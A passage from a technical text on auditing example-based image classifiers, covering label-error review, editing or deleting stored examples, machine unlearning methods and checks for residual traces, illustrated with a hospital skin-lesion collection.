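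Showing people whole training images probably carries the same risk. If a benign lesion with a ruler has five malignant neighbors with rulers, the wrong diagnosis looks well supported. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which found heat maps no more effective than the nearest training images. That result favors showing the nearest images, since they are the simpler explanation, but it doesn't show that they help people notice a confound.

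One remedy is to show the reviewer evidence against the recorded label. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) introduced CINCER, which pairs each suspicious example with the training example that most strongly supports the suspicion. The reviewer can relabel either or both. If a lesion labeled "benign" appears beside a very similar one labeled "malignant", she has to consider which label is wrong instead of simply approving the recorded one. The nearest neighbor can be a poor choice for the second example because it may have had little effect on the model. An influence function may choose an example that affects the model but has little to do with the suspicious one.

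An auditor who suspects a confound can ask for the nearest photographs with the opposite label. She would then see, for example, a malignant lesion with a ruler next to benign lesions with rulers.

An auditor can also misjudge why an encoder treats two images as similar. She may think that two lesions match because of their borders when the encoder matched them by skin color. A highlighted region is also ambiguous because it shows where a prototype responded, but not whether it responded to shape, color or texture. The auditor can test a possible reason by changing the image. For example, if she covers a ruler in the photo and the search still returns the same neighbors, the ruler did not cause the match.

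Reviewing the 610 photographs that a detector flagged in the hospital would take about an hour at six seconds each, or about five hours at a more realistic 30 seconds. Because long reviews are tiring, the auditor can divide the work into short sessions and shuffle the photographs so that the hardest don't all come last. She can also show some photographs twice to see whether the reviewer gives the same answer late in the day.

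### Measuring auditors with planted errors

An auditor can test how well her reviewers spot bad data by planting some and counting how much they find. In a copy of the collection, she swaps the labels of 60 photographs whose diagnoses were confirmed by biopsy. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the hospital has made before, since detectors find random errors more easily than errors made by people. The reviewers know that the copy contains planted errors, but not how many or where.

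She runs the detector on the copy first, because it determines which photographs the reviewers see. She then mixes in some unflagged photographs so that the reviewers can't assume every label is suspect. If the detector flags 40 of the 60 planted errors and the reviewers correct 32 of those, the reviewers' hit rate is 80%, but the discovery rate for the whole audit is 32 out of 60, or 53%.

If the audit also found 96 real errors, the collection probably contained about 180, so about 84 remain. With only 60 planted errors, the discovery rate could plausibly be from 41% to 65%, which puts the total between about 150 and 235. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

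A reviewer who rejects every label has a perfect hit rate, so the auditor also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of correct labels that the reviewers changed. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody planted, so a pathologist should check them before the auditor counts them.

Confounds require a different test, because a cue planted in hundreds of photographs gives each reviewer only one thing to discover. Here the auditor can follow Adebayo and colleagues, who planted cues in some networks' training data and used sound networks for comparison. She might paste a gray tag into many photographs with the same label and train a network on them. Before showing it to anyone, she checks that the network relies on the tag:

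$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\hat y(x+c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

The score is the share of images that switch to label *j*, the label that goes with the cue *c*, when the cue is added. It counts only images that don't already show the cue and that the network had given another label. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as confounded if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and every label they tested.

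In the first phase, which measures discovery, the reviewers get no hints and write down any irrelevant cue they notice. In the second, which measures confirmation, the auditor names several cues, including some she never planted, and asks which networks rely on them. With 12 reviewers who each inspect two confounded and two sound networks, she has 24 reviews of each kind. If they report a cue in 10 reviews of confounded networks and 6 of sound ones, the difference could easily be due to chance, and she has little reason to rely on the reviewers for discovery.

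Reviewers may also correctly report a cue that the auditor didn't plant, such as the ruler. She can add a ruler to test photographs and calculate the same score before she counts the report as a false alarm.

If the reviewers' decisions are used in a correction, accuracy might improve only because the network has trained for longer or on more images. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person accepts or rejects altered images for further training. The paper controls for the effect of extra training with a "random teacher", which accepts or rejects images at random. The auditor can likewise repeat the correction with random decisions and compare the results. Afterwards, she discards the copy and every network trained on it, so that no planted error affects a patient.

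## Deleting or relabeling a stored example

Once reviewers have confirmed that a photograph is bad, the auditor can delete its entry from the visual memory, correct its label, or give its vote less weight. Each edit takes effect at the next search and needs no training, but the three can change the classifier in quite different ways.

### One vote, edited by hand

Suppose a classifier of pet photographs uses rank voting with five neighbors. If the nearest neighbor has rank 1, the weights 1/(2 + rank) are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. Geirhos and colleagues start counting at 0, which makes every weight larger but gives the same winners in this example. A new photograph's neighbors, from nearest to farthest, are labeled cat, dog, dog, cat and cat. "Cat" gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.643 and "dog" gets 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.450, so the classifier answers "cat". The auditor then discovers that the nearest neighbor,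 labeled "cat", shows a dog.

| Edit to the nearest entry | Labels in order | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cat, dog, dog, cat, cat | 0.643 | 0.450 |
| Delete it | dog, dog, cat, cat, cat | 0.510 | 0.583 |
| Relabel it "dog" | dog, dog, dog, cat, cat | 0.310 | 0.783 |
| Cut its weight to 35% | cat, dog, dog, cat, cat | 0.426 | 0.450 |

After the deletion, the other four neighbors move up one rank and a sixth neighbor, labeled "cat", takes the last place. "Dog" wins, but only by 0.07. Relabeling the example instead doesn't change the ranks. It moves a third of a point from "cat" to "dog", so "dog" wins by 0.47.

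Relabeling the entry also leaves the answer less sensitive to later deletions. If the auditor deletes the entry and later has to remove either of the two remaining dogs, the answer changes back to "cat". If she relabels it instead, the answer stays "dog" after she removes any one of the three dogs.

Cutting the entry's weight corrects the answer only if the share she keeps, *γ*, is below about 0.42, because "cat" gets *γ*/3 + 0.310. Under soft pruning, an entry with three wrong votes keeps 44% of its weight, and "cat" still wins by 0.455 to 0.450. A fourth wrong vote lowers the share to 35%, and "dog" wins.

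### Choosing the edit

Relabeling suits a genuine photograph whose correct label is known from independent evidence, such as a biopsy. It also keeps data that deletion would remove. If the 120 labeling errors found in the hospital are all melanomas entered as benign, relabeling them increases the number of malignant photographs in the memory by 12%.

The neighbors' vote alone is not enough evidence to relabel an example. It contradicts the labels of all 12 melanomas without dark pigment, even though those labels are correct. Relabeling these melanomas would do even more harm than deleting them, because the 12 entries closest to the next such melanoma would then all be labeled "benign".

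Deletion is better when the problem is the picture rather than its label, such as a placeholder page that belongs to no category. It is also the only one of the three edits that meets a patient's request to withdraw her data, since a relabeled or downweighted photograph still affects the classifier's predictions.

Deleting tampered photographs and adding the originals from the camera files is safer than relabeling the tampered versions. The attacker's 50 photographs with a blue square show real melanomas, and relabeling them "malignant" would close the backdoor. But if the encoder responds strongly to the square, benign lesions with a blue square would then retrieve 50 malignant neighbors.

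Reducing the weight is reasonable for entries that reviewers disagree about or that nobody has time to review. In the pruning experiment on ImageNet, it raised accuracy slightly more than deletion did, and the auditor can reverse it at any time. It doesn't help much with confounded data, though. To make rulers uninformative by reweighting alone, she would have to cut the weight of each of the 600 malignant photographs with a ruler to less than 1%, which is almost the same as deleting them.

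### Deleting a learned token

A visual memory is easy to edit, but a trained network is often more accurate. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tried to combine these advantages in *Models Designed to Forget*. Their method, MUNKEY, trains a network to keep what is specific to each image in an entry that can be deleted.

The network is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. MUNKEY adds a vector to the sequence, a token that belongs to a single training image. Each memory entry has a fixed key, which a frozen encoder computes from the image, and a token of 128 numbers, which training adjusts along with the network's weights.

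The network might ignore the tokens and memorize the images in its weights, or rely on the tokens and learn little from the images. To discourage both, training randomly hides either the image or the token. On CIFAR-10, it hides the image 10% of the time and the token 30% of the time, replacing the hidden input with a learned placeholder.

A new image has no token of its own, so the network also has to learn to use the tokens of similar images. In a fifth of the training steps, it receives the average of two to 16 neighbors' tokens instead of the image's own token. These steps adjust the network but not the neighbors' tokens, which keeps one image's details out of another image's token.

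To classify a new image *q*, MUNKEY retrieves the four entries with the most similar keys, runs the network once with each token, and averages the label scores:

$$\hat y=\sum_{j=1}^{4}w_j\,f_\theta\big([z_q,v'_j]\big),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j/0.07}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/0.07}}$$

Here $z_q$ stands for the patches of the new image, $v'_j$ for the token of neighbor *j* after a layer that adjusts its size, $f_\theta$ for the network, and $s_j$ for the cosine similarity of the keys. The weights are the same as in softmax voting.

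Forgetting an image means removing its key and token. In practice, Laguna and colleagues set the entry's similarity to minus infinity so that no search can return it. This takes practically no time, while the methods they compared it with needed between 106 and 1,941 seconds on CIFAR-10. Masking only hides the entry, so if a patient has asked for her data to be erased, the hospital must also wipe the entry from storage.

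Relabeling is harder because the entry contains no label that the auditor could change. The label's effect is spread through the token and the shared weights. She could train a new token on the corrected label with everything else fixed, but the old label would still affect the shared weights.

### Comparing MUNKEY with retraining

After the deletion, Laguna and colleagues measure accuracy on test images, retained images and forgotten images, and the success of a membership inference attack, which is an attempt to tell whether an image was in the training set. They compare these four measurements with those for a model retrained without the forgotten images, and average the four differences. This average gap, in percentage points, would be close to zero after perfect unlearning. The table shows the gaps after forgetting a random 10% of the training images.

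| Data | MUNKEY's gap | Best competitor's gap | Test accuracy, retrained MUNKEY | Test accuracy, retrained standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 2.71 | 92.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.15 | 7.12 | 76.2% | 47.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.61 | 9.31 | 70.6% | 36.7% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 1.27 | 2.93 | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 97.6% | 96.9% |
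| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 99.0% | 98.6% |

On DermaMNIST, the best competing method continues training with random labels on the images to be forgotten. On the other datasets, the best competing method was NegGrad+, which trains the network to do worse on the images to be forgotten and well on the others.

The last two columns show why each method should be compared with a retrained version of itself. MUNKEY uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so even a MUNKEY model that never saw the forgotten images is 14 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the standard network. Comparing MUNKEY with the standard network would therefore show a large gap however well MUNKEY forgot the images.

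The encoder's help also makes a small gap easier to achieve. A retrained MUNKEY model gets 92% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images right, so a model that still classified all of them correctly after deletion would score only 8 points too high, compared with up to 22 for the standard network. MUNKEY's lead is largest on the three sets of everyday objects, where the encoder helps most, and disappears on blood cells and tissue. Laguna and colleagues tested the encoder's influence by training a small encoder on a separate fifth of the data, and MUNKEY's gap remained low.

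DermaMNIST is the dataset closest to the hospital's case. With a forget set of 2% of its images instead of 10%, MUNKEY's gap was 1.57 and NegGrad+'s was 1.61, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The hospital's 120 photographs are 1.2% of its collection, so speed may be MUNKEY's main advantage in an audit of that size.

A classifier can be highly accurate on forgotten images even when the deletion worked, because a network trained on other frogs will usually recognize a frog it has never seen. Laguna and colleagues deleted one CIFAR-10 image in each of 20 separate trials. MUNKEY still classified 19 of the 20 images correctly, and the retrained models classified 18 correctly.

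If a model is much more accurate on deleted examples than a model retrained without them, it may still retain information about those examples. In one variant, the network received the fixed key instead of a learned token. After deletion, it still classified 99% of the deleted skin photographs correctly, compared with 80% for its retrained version. Since the key couldn't change during training, the network presumably memorized the images in its shared weights, which deleting an entry doesn't change. With learned tokens, accuracy was 84% after deletion and 80% after retraining.

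After Laguna and colleagues deleted all 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, MUNKEY still gave 3.7% of them the deleted label, while the retrained model never did. No remaining entry came from an image with that label, so the shared weights must have retained something about the class. Laguna and colleagues say that training encourages the separation between entries and shared weights but does not formally guarantee it.

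If its encoder never saw the deleted data, the plain visual memory guarantees exact deletion, which MUNKEY does not. But it was less accurate on DermaMNIST, where a vote among neighbors with the same encoder reached 74.6%, compared with 81.1% for MUNKEY.

### Slots that serve many examples

The discrete key-value bottleneck stores knowledge in a fixed number of slots that the training images share. Träuble and colleagues designed it in 2023 for learning from changing data. Shah, Träuble and colleagues used it to make a trained model forget data in *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023).

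A frozen encoder turns an image into a feature vector, and fixed random projections turn that vector into 256 shorter ones. Each short vector selects the slot or slots with the nearest keys from its own codebook of 4,096 slots. The classifier averages the values in the selected slots to get the label scores. Before training on labels, the builder spreads the keys over the features of the training images and then freezes them. Training adjusts only the values, and each image changes only the values in the slots it selects.

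Shah and colleagues remove a class by masking slots so that no image can select them again. In one version, they run all the training images of the class through the model and mask the slots that those images select most often. In the other, they take a random sample from the class and mask every slot that the sample selects. Images of that class must then select other slots, whose values don't support the label.

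On CIFAR-10 with CLIP as the encoder, the classifier started with 96.5% accuracy on the class to be forgotten and 92.6% on the other nine. Masking between 170,000 and 180,000 of the roughly one million slots reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose slightly to 92.9%. The version based on a sample needed 3,000 to 3,400 of the 5,000 training images to achieve the same result.

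Shah and colleagues compared this with SCRUB, which trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained data and diverge from them on the data to be forgotten. They applied SCRUB to a linear classifier on the same encoder. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the remaining classes after each method had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. LACUNA-100 is a set of photographs of 100 celebrities.

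| Data | Bottleneck, most-used slots masked | Linear classifier with SCRUB | Linear classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.36% | +1.62% | +1.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.20% | −0.91% | −0.39% |
| LACUNA-100 | −0.17% | −1.10% | −2.03% |
| ImageNet | +0.15% | +7.31% | +5.16% |

Shah and colleagues count the smallest change in accuracy as the best result, which favors the bottleneck. But a rise in accuracy does no harm, and SCRUB improved the classifier on two of the four datasets, perhaps because it continued training a linear layer that had not finished. The table also doesn't include a bottleneck retrained without the forgotten class, so it doesn't show how close masking comes to exact unlearning. The reduction in computation is clearer, since masking needed about a thirtieth of SCRUB's forward computation on CIFAR-10, less than a thousandth on ImageNet, and no gradient calculations.

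These tests remove whole classes because masking slots would not cleanly remove a single photograph. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if each selects one of the 4,096 slots in a codebook, about 12 images share each slot on average. Masking one photograph's slots would therefore remove values that other photographs helped to train. It would also fail to remove the photograph's influence, because the search would select the next-nearest keys instead. Shah and colleagues explain that these keys usually lie in the same cluster and support the same label.

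Masking slots to remove a labeling error could even have the opposite effect from what the auditor wants. A melanoma mislabeled as benign still looks like a melanoma, so it mostly selects slots that correctly labeled melanomas also use. Masking those slots would remove evidence for "malignant" along with the error.

Removing several classes also harms accuracy as they begin to share slots. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes fell markedly once Shah and colleagues removed more than six classes by sampling images, or more than eight by masking the most-used slots. The bottleneck could help a hospital drop an entire diagnostic category, but it can't correct 120 scattered photographs.

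### Corrections added to a finished network

An ordinary network has no entries to edit, but engineers can add some after training. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (*Aging with GRACE*, 2023) add a table of key-value slots at one layer of a trained network without changing its weights. They developed the method for language models that keep making new mistakes while in use.

When the network makes a mistake, the vector *h* that enters the chosen layer becomes the key of a new slot. Gradient descent then finds a value that leads to the correct answer when it replaces the layer's output. Each slot also has a radius that limits how far the correction reaches. If *i* is the slot with the nearest key, the layer's output becomes

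$$h'=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if }\lVert h-k_i\rVert\le\varepsilon_i\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $k_i$, $v_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are the slot's key, value and radius, and *f* is the original layer. Outside every radius, the network behaves exactly as before. If a later mistake close to an existing key needs the same answer, the program enlarges the radius to cover it. If it needs a different answer, the program adds a second slot and shrinks both radii to half the distance between the keys.

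Suppose the network called a melanoma benign, and the auditor adds a correction with a radius of 1 around that photograph. A second photograph of the same lesion under different light might lie at distance 1.4 and still get the wrong answer. A harmless mole at distance 0.6 would be called malignant, even if the network had classified it correctly before. If she adds a correction for the mole, both radii shrink to 0.3, and the first correction no longer covers another photograph of the melanoma at distance 0.5.

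The same problem occurs in language models when a question is rephrased. Two wordings of one question can produce vectors that are far apart, while two questions with similar wording but different answers can produce vectors that are close together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *WISE* that editing methods that retrieve stored activations rarely change unrelated answers but generalize poorly to new wordings. MEMOIR (2025) stores each edit in a small subset of the weights of an added memory layer. It compares the features active for a new question with the pattern saved for each edit, which makes a rephrased question more likely to retrieve the correction.

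The auditor can change the answer in such a slot by training a new value, and she can undo a correction completely by deleting the slot. But the slot stores only the correction, and the bad training example still affects the network's weights. If 80 mislabeled melanomas have made the network less sensitive to irregular borders, it may still misclassify any lesion outside the slots' radii. Editors are therefore useful for stopping a known mistake quickly while somebody prepares a proper repair.

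### Checks after an edit

The auditor should save the predictions and vote totals before she changes anything. After the edit, she should first repeat the search that exposed the error. If the prediction is still wrong, the entry may not have been the only cause.

Deleting a mislabeled example may leave the wrong answer in place, commonly because the memory also holds a near-duplicate with the same wrong label. Suppose the mislabeled dog in the worked example had a copy as the next nearest neighbor, so that the five nearest labels were cat, cat, dog, dog and cat. Deleting the first "cat" moves the copy into first place. If the next neighbor is also labeled "cat", then "cat" wins the vote by 0.643 to 0.450, and the classifier is as confident in the wrong answer as it was before the first edit in that example. The person editing the memory can find such copies by searching it with the deleted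 entry's feature vector. If she deleted the entry for privacy reasons, she must then discard that vector too.

Next she checks the images whose predictions the edits could have changed. With an exact search and a fixed *k*, these are the images that have an edited entry among their *k* nearest neighbors. Each entry appears in *k* such lists on average, so with *k* = 25, editing 120 of the hospital's photographs would typically affect at most about 3,000 of the 10,000 images. She can rerun the leave-one-out test on only those images and have a doctor look at every prediction that changed. MUNKEY allows a similar shortcut because it retrieves only four entries. Changing the weights of an ordinary network, however, could change any prediction.

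Some predictions stay the same but become fragile. In the worked example, "dog" won by only 0.07 after the deletion, and one more deletion would have reversed the prediction. She can list the decisions whose lead has shrunk most and inspect their neighbors before making further edits. If the hospital relies on a certified radius, she has to recalculate it for these images.

She should also update any weights that came from counting wrong votes. When a mislabeled photograph served as a test image in that count, votes from neighbors with the correct label were counted as wrong because they disagreed with it. Under soft pruning, one mislabeled photograph can reduce the weights of as many as 100 good neighbors. After correcting its label, she has to repeat the count to restore their weights.

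## What a deleted example leaves behind in the shared layers

A deleted photograph can still affect a classifier, because deleting its entry does not undo its effects on the parts it shared with other photographs. It may have helped train the encoder, which is used to measure the similarity of all the others. The weights of other units may have been fitted while the photograph was in the training set. The builder may also have used it to decide where to place the keys or prototypes.

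### Weights fitted alongside the deleted example

In ALCOVE, a mislabeled exemplar increases the weights of similar exemplars, and deleting its unit doesn't reverse the increase. If melanomas A and B have a similarity of 0.5 and B is mislabeled as benign, training gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of −2. Deleting B leaves A's weight at 2, whereas training without B would have made it 1.

This can change a diagnosis. Suppose a harmless mole has a similarity of 0.4 to A, and other units, whose weights B did not affect, subtract 0.6 from its score. The edited network scores it 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and classifies it as malignant. A network trained without B scores it 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and classifies it as benign. Deleting B leaves the network favoring "malignant" because A's weight had grown to offset B's wrong "benign" label.

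Relabeling by hand doesn't help either. If the auditor reverses the sign of B's weight, both melanomas score 3, whereas training on the correct labels would have given each unit a weight of 2/3 and each melanoma a score of 1.

A deleted example leaves no influence behind if the classifier uses fixed votes over a frozen, independent encoder, and if the number of neighbors and any pruning weights don't depend on that example. In a network like ALCOVE, the auditor can refit the output weights on the remaining examples, but she also has to refit the attention strengths if training adjusted them.

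Deleting an example from an editable memory doesn't remove what an ordinary network attached to that memory has learned from it. Laguna and colleagues trained a vision transformer on skin-lesion images and added its label scores to those from a memory of fixed keys and labels. After they deleted 10% of the training images from the memory, the combined classifier still labeled every deleted image correctly, because the transformer had memorized the images in its own weights. A version retrained without those images labeled 75.5% of them correctly. A membership inference attack scored 61.5 on the deleted images, where 50 is chance, and 49.3 after retraining.

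### Keys placed with the deleted example

In the discrete key-value bottleneck, a deleted example can also leave a trace in the positions of the keys. Before training on labels, Shah and colleagues set these positions using moving averages of the training images' features, and those images include the class they later remove. Masking does not move the remaining keys, so their positions still partly depend on the removed images.

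This step uses no labels, so a labeling error can't affect it, but tampered pixels or a patient's withdrawn photograph can. The effect of one photograph is usually small. If each photograph moves a key 1% of the way toward itself, one photograph's share of the key's position falls to about 0.4% after 100 more. But even a small shift can send another photograph to a different slot, which then learns from that photograph's label.

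The builder can avoid this by using public photographs to place the keys. But if those photographs don't look like the hospital's lesions, many keys will lie where no lesion selects them, and more lesions will have to share each remaining key.

### Encoders that have seen the data

Published tests don't always follow the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to keep removable data out of the encoder. Shah and colleagues used ImageNet as one of their test sets, and one of their two encoders was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. Masking slots reduced accuracy on the forgotten ImageNet class to zero, even though the encoder had learned that class from labeled photographs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a pretrained encoder might retain some information about the forgotten data.

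The small gap between MUNKEY and its retrained version on Tiny ImageNet has a similar weakness as evidence. Both used the same encoder, which had already seen those images at a different resolution, so comparing them can't detect anything the encoder learned from the deleted images. Laguna and colleagues treat the encoder's pretraining as outside the scope of their method.

The MUNKEY paper did test the transformer, which reads the image and the token and is the part of MUNKEY that learns from the hospital's kind of data. After 10% of the training images were deleted, the whole memory was switched off so that the transformer saw only the image, and the membership attack was repeated.

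| Data | Accuracy with memory | Accuracy without memory | Membership score without memory | Same score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 39.1% | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| DermaMNIST | 81.1% | 37.7% | 50.8 | 50.2 |

The attack did barely better than chance, which is some evidence that the transformer had not memorized the deleted images. But without its memory, the network works so poorly that its outputs may no longer reflect what its weights contain. Laguna and colleagues call this a stress test, because the network never runs this way in normal use.

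With the small encoder trained on a separate fifth of the data, the average gap was 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on DermaMNIST. But test accuracy was lower than with the usual pretrained encoder on the same split. It fell from 92.3% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.6% to 74.4% on DermaMNIST.

### Looking for traces in the features

A network can stop predicting a forgotten class while its features still separate that class from the others. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a linear probe in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They froze the features of an edited network, trained a new linear classifier on them with images from every class, and measured how well it recognized the forgotten class. Before the probe, every edited network in the table had an accuracy of 0.2% or less on that class.

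| Network | Probe accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class | Probe accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Trained further with random labels for the class | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. A network trained without airplane images still learns features, such as edges and sky, that help a probe recognize airplanes. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network retains information about the deleted images. On CIFAR-10, the random-label network's 92.5% is suspicious because it is 15 points above the retrained network's result. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network had the highest probe accuracy.

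Gao and colleagues look for methods that push probe accuracy below the retrained network's. One of their methods lowered it to 31% on CIFAR-10. That might suit an owner who wants the class to be hard to recover, but it is further from exact unlearning than SCRUB's result.

They also found that a method can pass the usual tests by changing only the last layer. Doing this with random labels reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept 93.4% accuracy on the others, without changing the encoder. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that several methods mainly modify the last layer even when they can change every layer. Deleting every entry of a class from a visual memory is similar because it removes the labels' effect on the vote but doesn't change the encoder.

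*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) adds a test in which the attacker retrains only the last layer, without labels from the forgotten class. If the network recognizes that class again, the knowledge can't have come from the attacker's labels.

### Comparing the encoder with retrained ones

*Erase at the Core* (2026) cites an argument that the features of a network that has truly forgotten should diverge from the original's. But damage also makes features diverge. A better comparison is with networks that never saw the deleted data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten such networks on CIFAR-10 without one class and measured how much their features differed from one another. They used centered kernel alignment:

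$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

Each row of *X* is one network's feature vector for an image, minus the average vector, and *Y* holds the other network's vectors for the same images. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the similarity between every pair of images in the first network's features, and $YY^{\top}$ does the same for the second. The formula takes the cosine between these two sets of similarities, so it equals 1 if they are proportional.

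For images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. The scores for all seven unlearning methods fell outside that range. Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on five images of the class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it.

| Network | Membership score | Similarity to retrained networks | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
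| Retrained | 26.3% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 0.52 | 4–5 |
| SSD (weakens the weights that matter most to the class) | 4.9% | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D (also edits the features) | 11.0% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac (random labels) | 4.2% | 0.09 | Not reached |

Every network in the table had almost no accuracy on the forgotten class before fine-tuning. The original network's membership score was 81.1%. The SSD and Amnesiac networks scored far below the retrained network, which is also a sign that they don't behave like networks that never saw the class, even though researchers usually treat a lower score as better.

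The checks give conflicting results for individual methods. Amnesiac's features were the least like those of retrained networks, yet it never relearned the class in the time allowed. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes had dropped to zero by then, so its speed is weak evidence of what it had retained. The clearest evidence of surviving knowledge came from SSD, which relearned the class sooner than any retrained network and kept an accuracy of about 80% on the other classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained networks.

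A difference in features isn't always harmful. If two networks' features are the same except that one number is twice as large in the second, a linear classifier can halve the matching weight and give identical answers. A visual memory can't compensate, because it compares the feature vectors directly, and doubling one number can change which neighbors it finds. Comparing two networks' features is therefore more relevant to a memory than to a linear classifier.

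The tests by Gao and Yong and their colleagues all involve removing whole classes. The hospital's auditor can't use a probe that recognizes melanomas to check for traces of 120 mislabeled melanoma photographs, because the encoder also learned about skin lesions from thousands of others. She could instead train ten encoders without the 120 and check whether the one in use arranges those photographs unusually compared with them, but she could then just switch to one of the ten. The comparison is more useful to a developer who tests a removal method on a small collection before anyone relies on it.

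| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Different outputs for deleted photographs and similar unseen ones | A rule that applies equally to both |
| Linear probe | Information about a class that remains in the features | Traces of single photographs |
| Speed of relearning | Knowledge that a few examples can restore | Traces that don't make relearning faster |
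| Comparison with retrained encoders | An unusual arrangement of the features | Faults that the retained data also teach |

### Backdoors and confounds that membership tests miss

Membership inference works best when a network has memorized details of particular examples, such as one patient's lesion, whereas a backdoor is a general rule. Suppose the hospital used the labels of the 50 photographs with a blue square to train its encoder, and the encoder learned to place any lesion with a square among the benign moles. After the auditor deletes all 50 entries, the encoder still places a new melanoma with a square among benign moles, and the memory classifies it as benign from the votes of correctly labeled photographs.

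A membership attack would compare the 50 deleted photographs with new ones that also show a square. If the classifier labels both groups benign with 97% confidence, the attack can do no better than chance, even though the backdoor works perfectly. The deleted photographs become harder to identify from the classifier's answers as the trigger works more reliably on new images.

Deleting examples to remove a confound can reverse the error. Suppose the auditor deletes 596 of the 600 malignant photographs that show a ruler, so that rulers no longer predict cancer in the memory. The encoder was trained on all 600, so rulers still strongly affect its output, and nearly all of the 25 nearest neighbors of a lesion beside a ruler also show rulers. The memory still holds 94 photographs with rulers, and 90 of them are benign. The classifier used to call most lesions beside a ruler malignant, and now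 it calls nearly all of them benign, including the melanomas. A membership test on the 596 deleted photographs wouldn't reveal this error.

She has to test for the fault itself by comparing diagnoses with and without the square or the ruler. For a backdoor, she can also measure how far the square moves each feature vector and compare that with the shift in an encoder that never saw the poisoned photographs, since any encoder responds to a square to some extent.

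### Keeping the encoder clean

The simplest remedy is to use an encoder trained on other people's photographs. This needn't reduce accuracy much, even for medical images. With CLIP and DINOv2 as the encoder, MUNKEY reached 81.4% and 82.2% accuracy on DermaMNIST, slightly higher than with its usual encoder. But the auditor needs to know what the encoder was trained on, because images gathered from the web may include photographs that a hospital has published.

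If no public encoder suits the data, the hospital can set aside some of its own photographs to train one. The experiment with a fifth of the data showed that an encoder trained on so few images can be much less accurate. The hospital also can't cleanly delete any of these photographs later, so it should choose ones with confirmed diagnoses and lasting consent.

A hospital that trains the encoder on all its photographs can periodically retrain it without the deleted ones. If the hospital started from a public encoder, it can keep the original weights and repeat only its own part of the training. In the experiments by Laguna and colleagues, one pass over DermaMNIST with a small transformer took 25 seconds, so 100 passes would take about 40 minutes. A larger encoder would take longer. After each retraining, the hospital would also have to recompute every feature vector, pruning weight and certified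 radius. With monthly retraining, a deleted photograph would keep affecting the encoder for two weeks on average.

Differentially private training limits every example's influence in advance, so nobody needs to know which examples are bad. The training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. For any two collections *D* and *D′* that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible encoders, the training algorithm $\mathcal A$ then satisfies

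$$P\big(\mathcal A(D)\in S\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(\mathcal A(D')\in S\big)+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring $\delta$, one photograph can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11%. This is a useful guarantee for a single patient who withdraws her data. For a group of *m* photographs, however, the factor grows to $e^{m\varepsilon}$. For the hospital's 120 mislabeled photographs it is about 163,000, which guarantees practically nothing.

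The hospital could choose a much smaller $\varepsilon$ to cover the whole group, but the extra noise this requires would lower accuracy further. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would also limit what the encoder can learn from small groups of good photographs, such as the 12 melanomas without dark pigment.

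## Splitting a model by data source so that a source can be removed exactly

Retraining a whole network to remove 120 bad photographs repeats all the work of training it. If the builder divides the data before training so that each source affects only certain parts of the model, the operator can later remove a source by retraining or discarding just those parts.

### One network for each shard

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA training, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The builder randomly divides the training data into *S* shards that don't overlap and trains a separate network on each, and the networks exchange no information during training. To classify an image, the program runs all the networks and takes a majority vote or averages their probabilities. To delete a photograph, the operator removes it from its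 shard and retrains that shard's network. Deep partition aggregation uses a similar layout to defend against poisoning.

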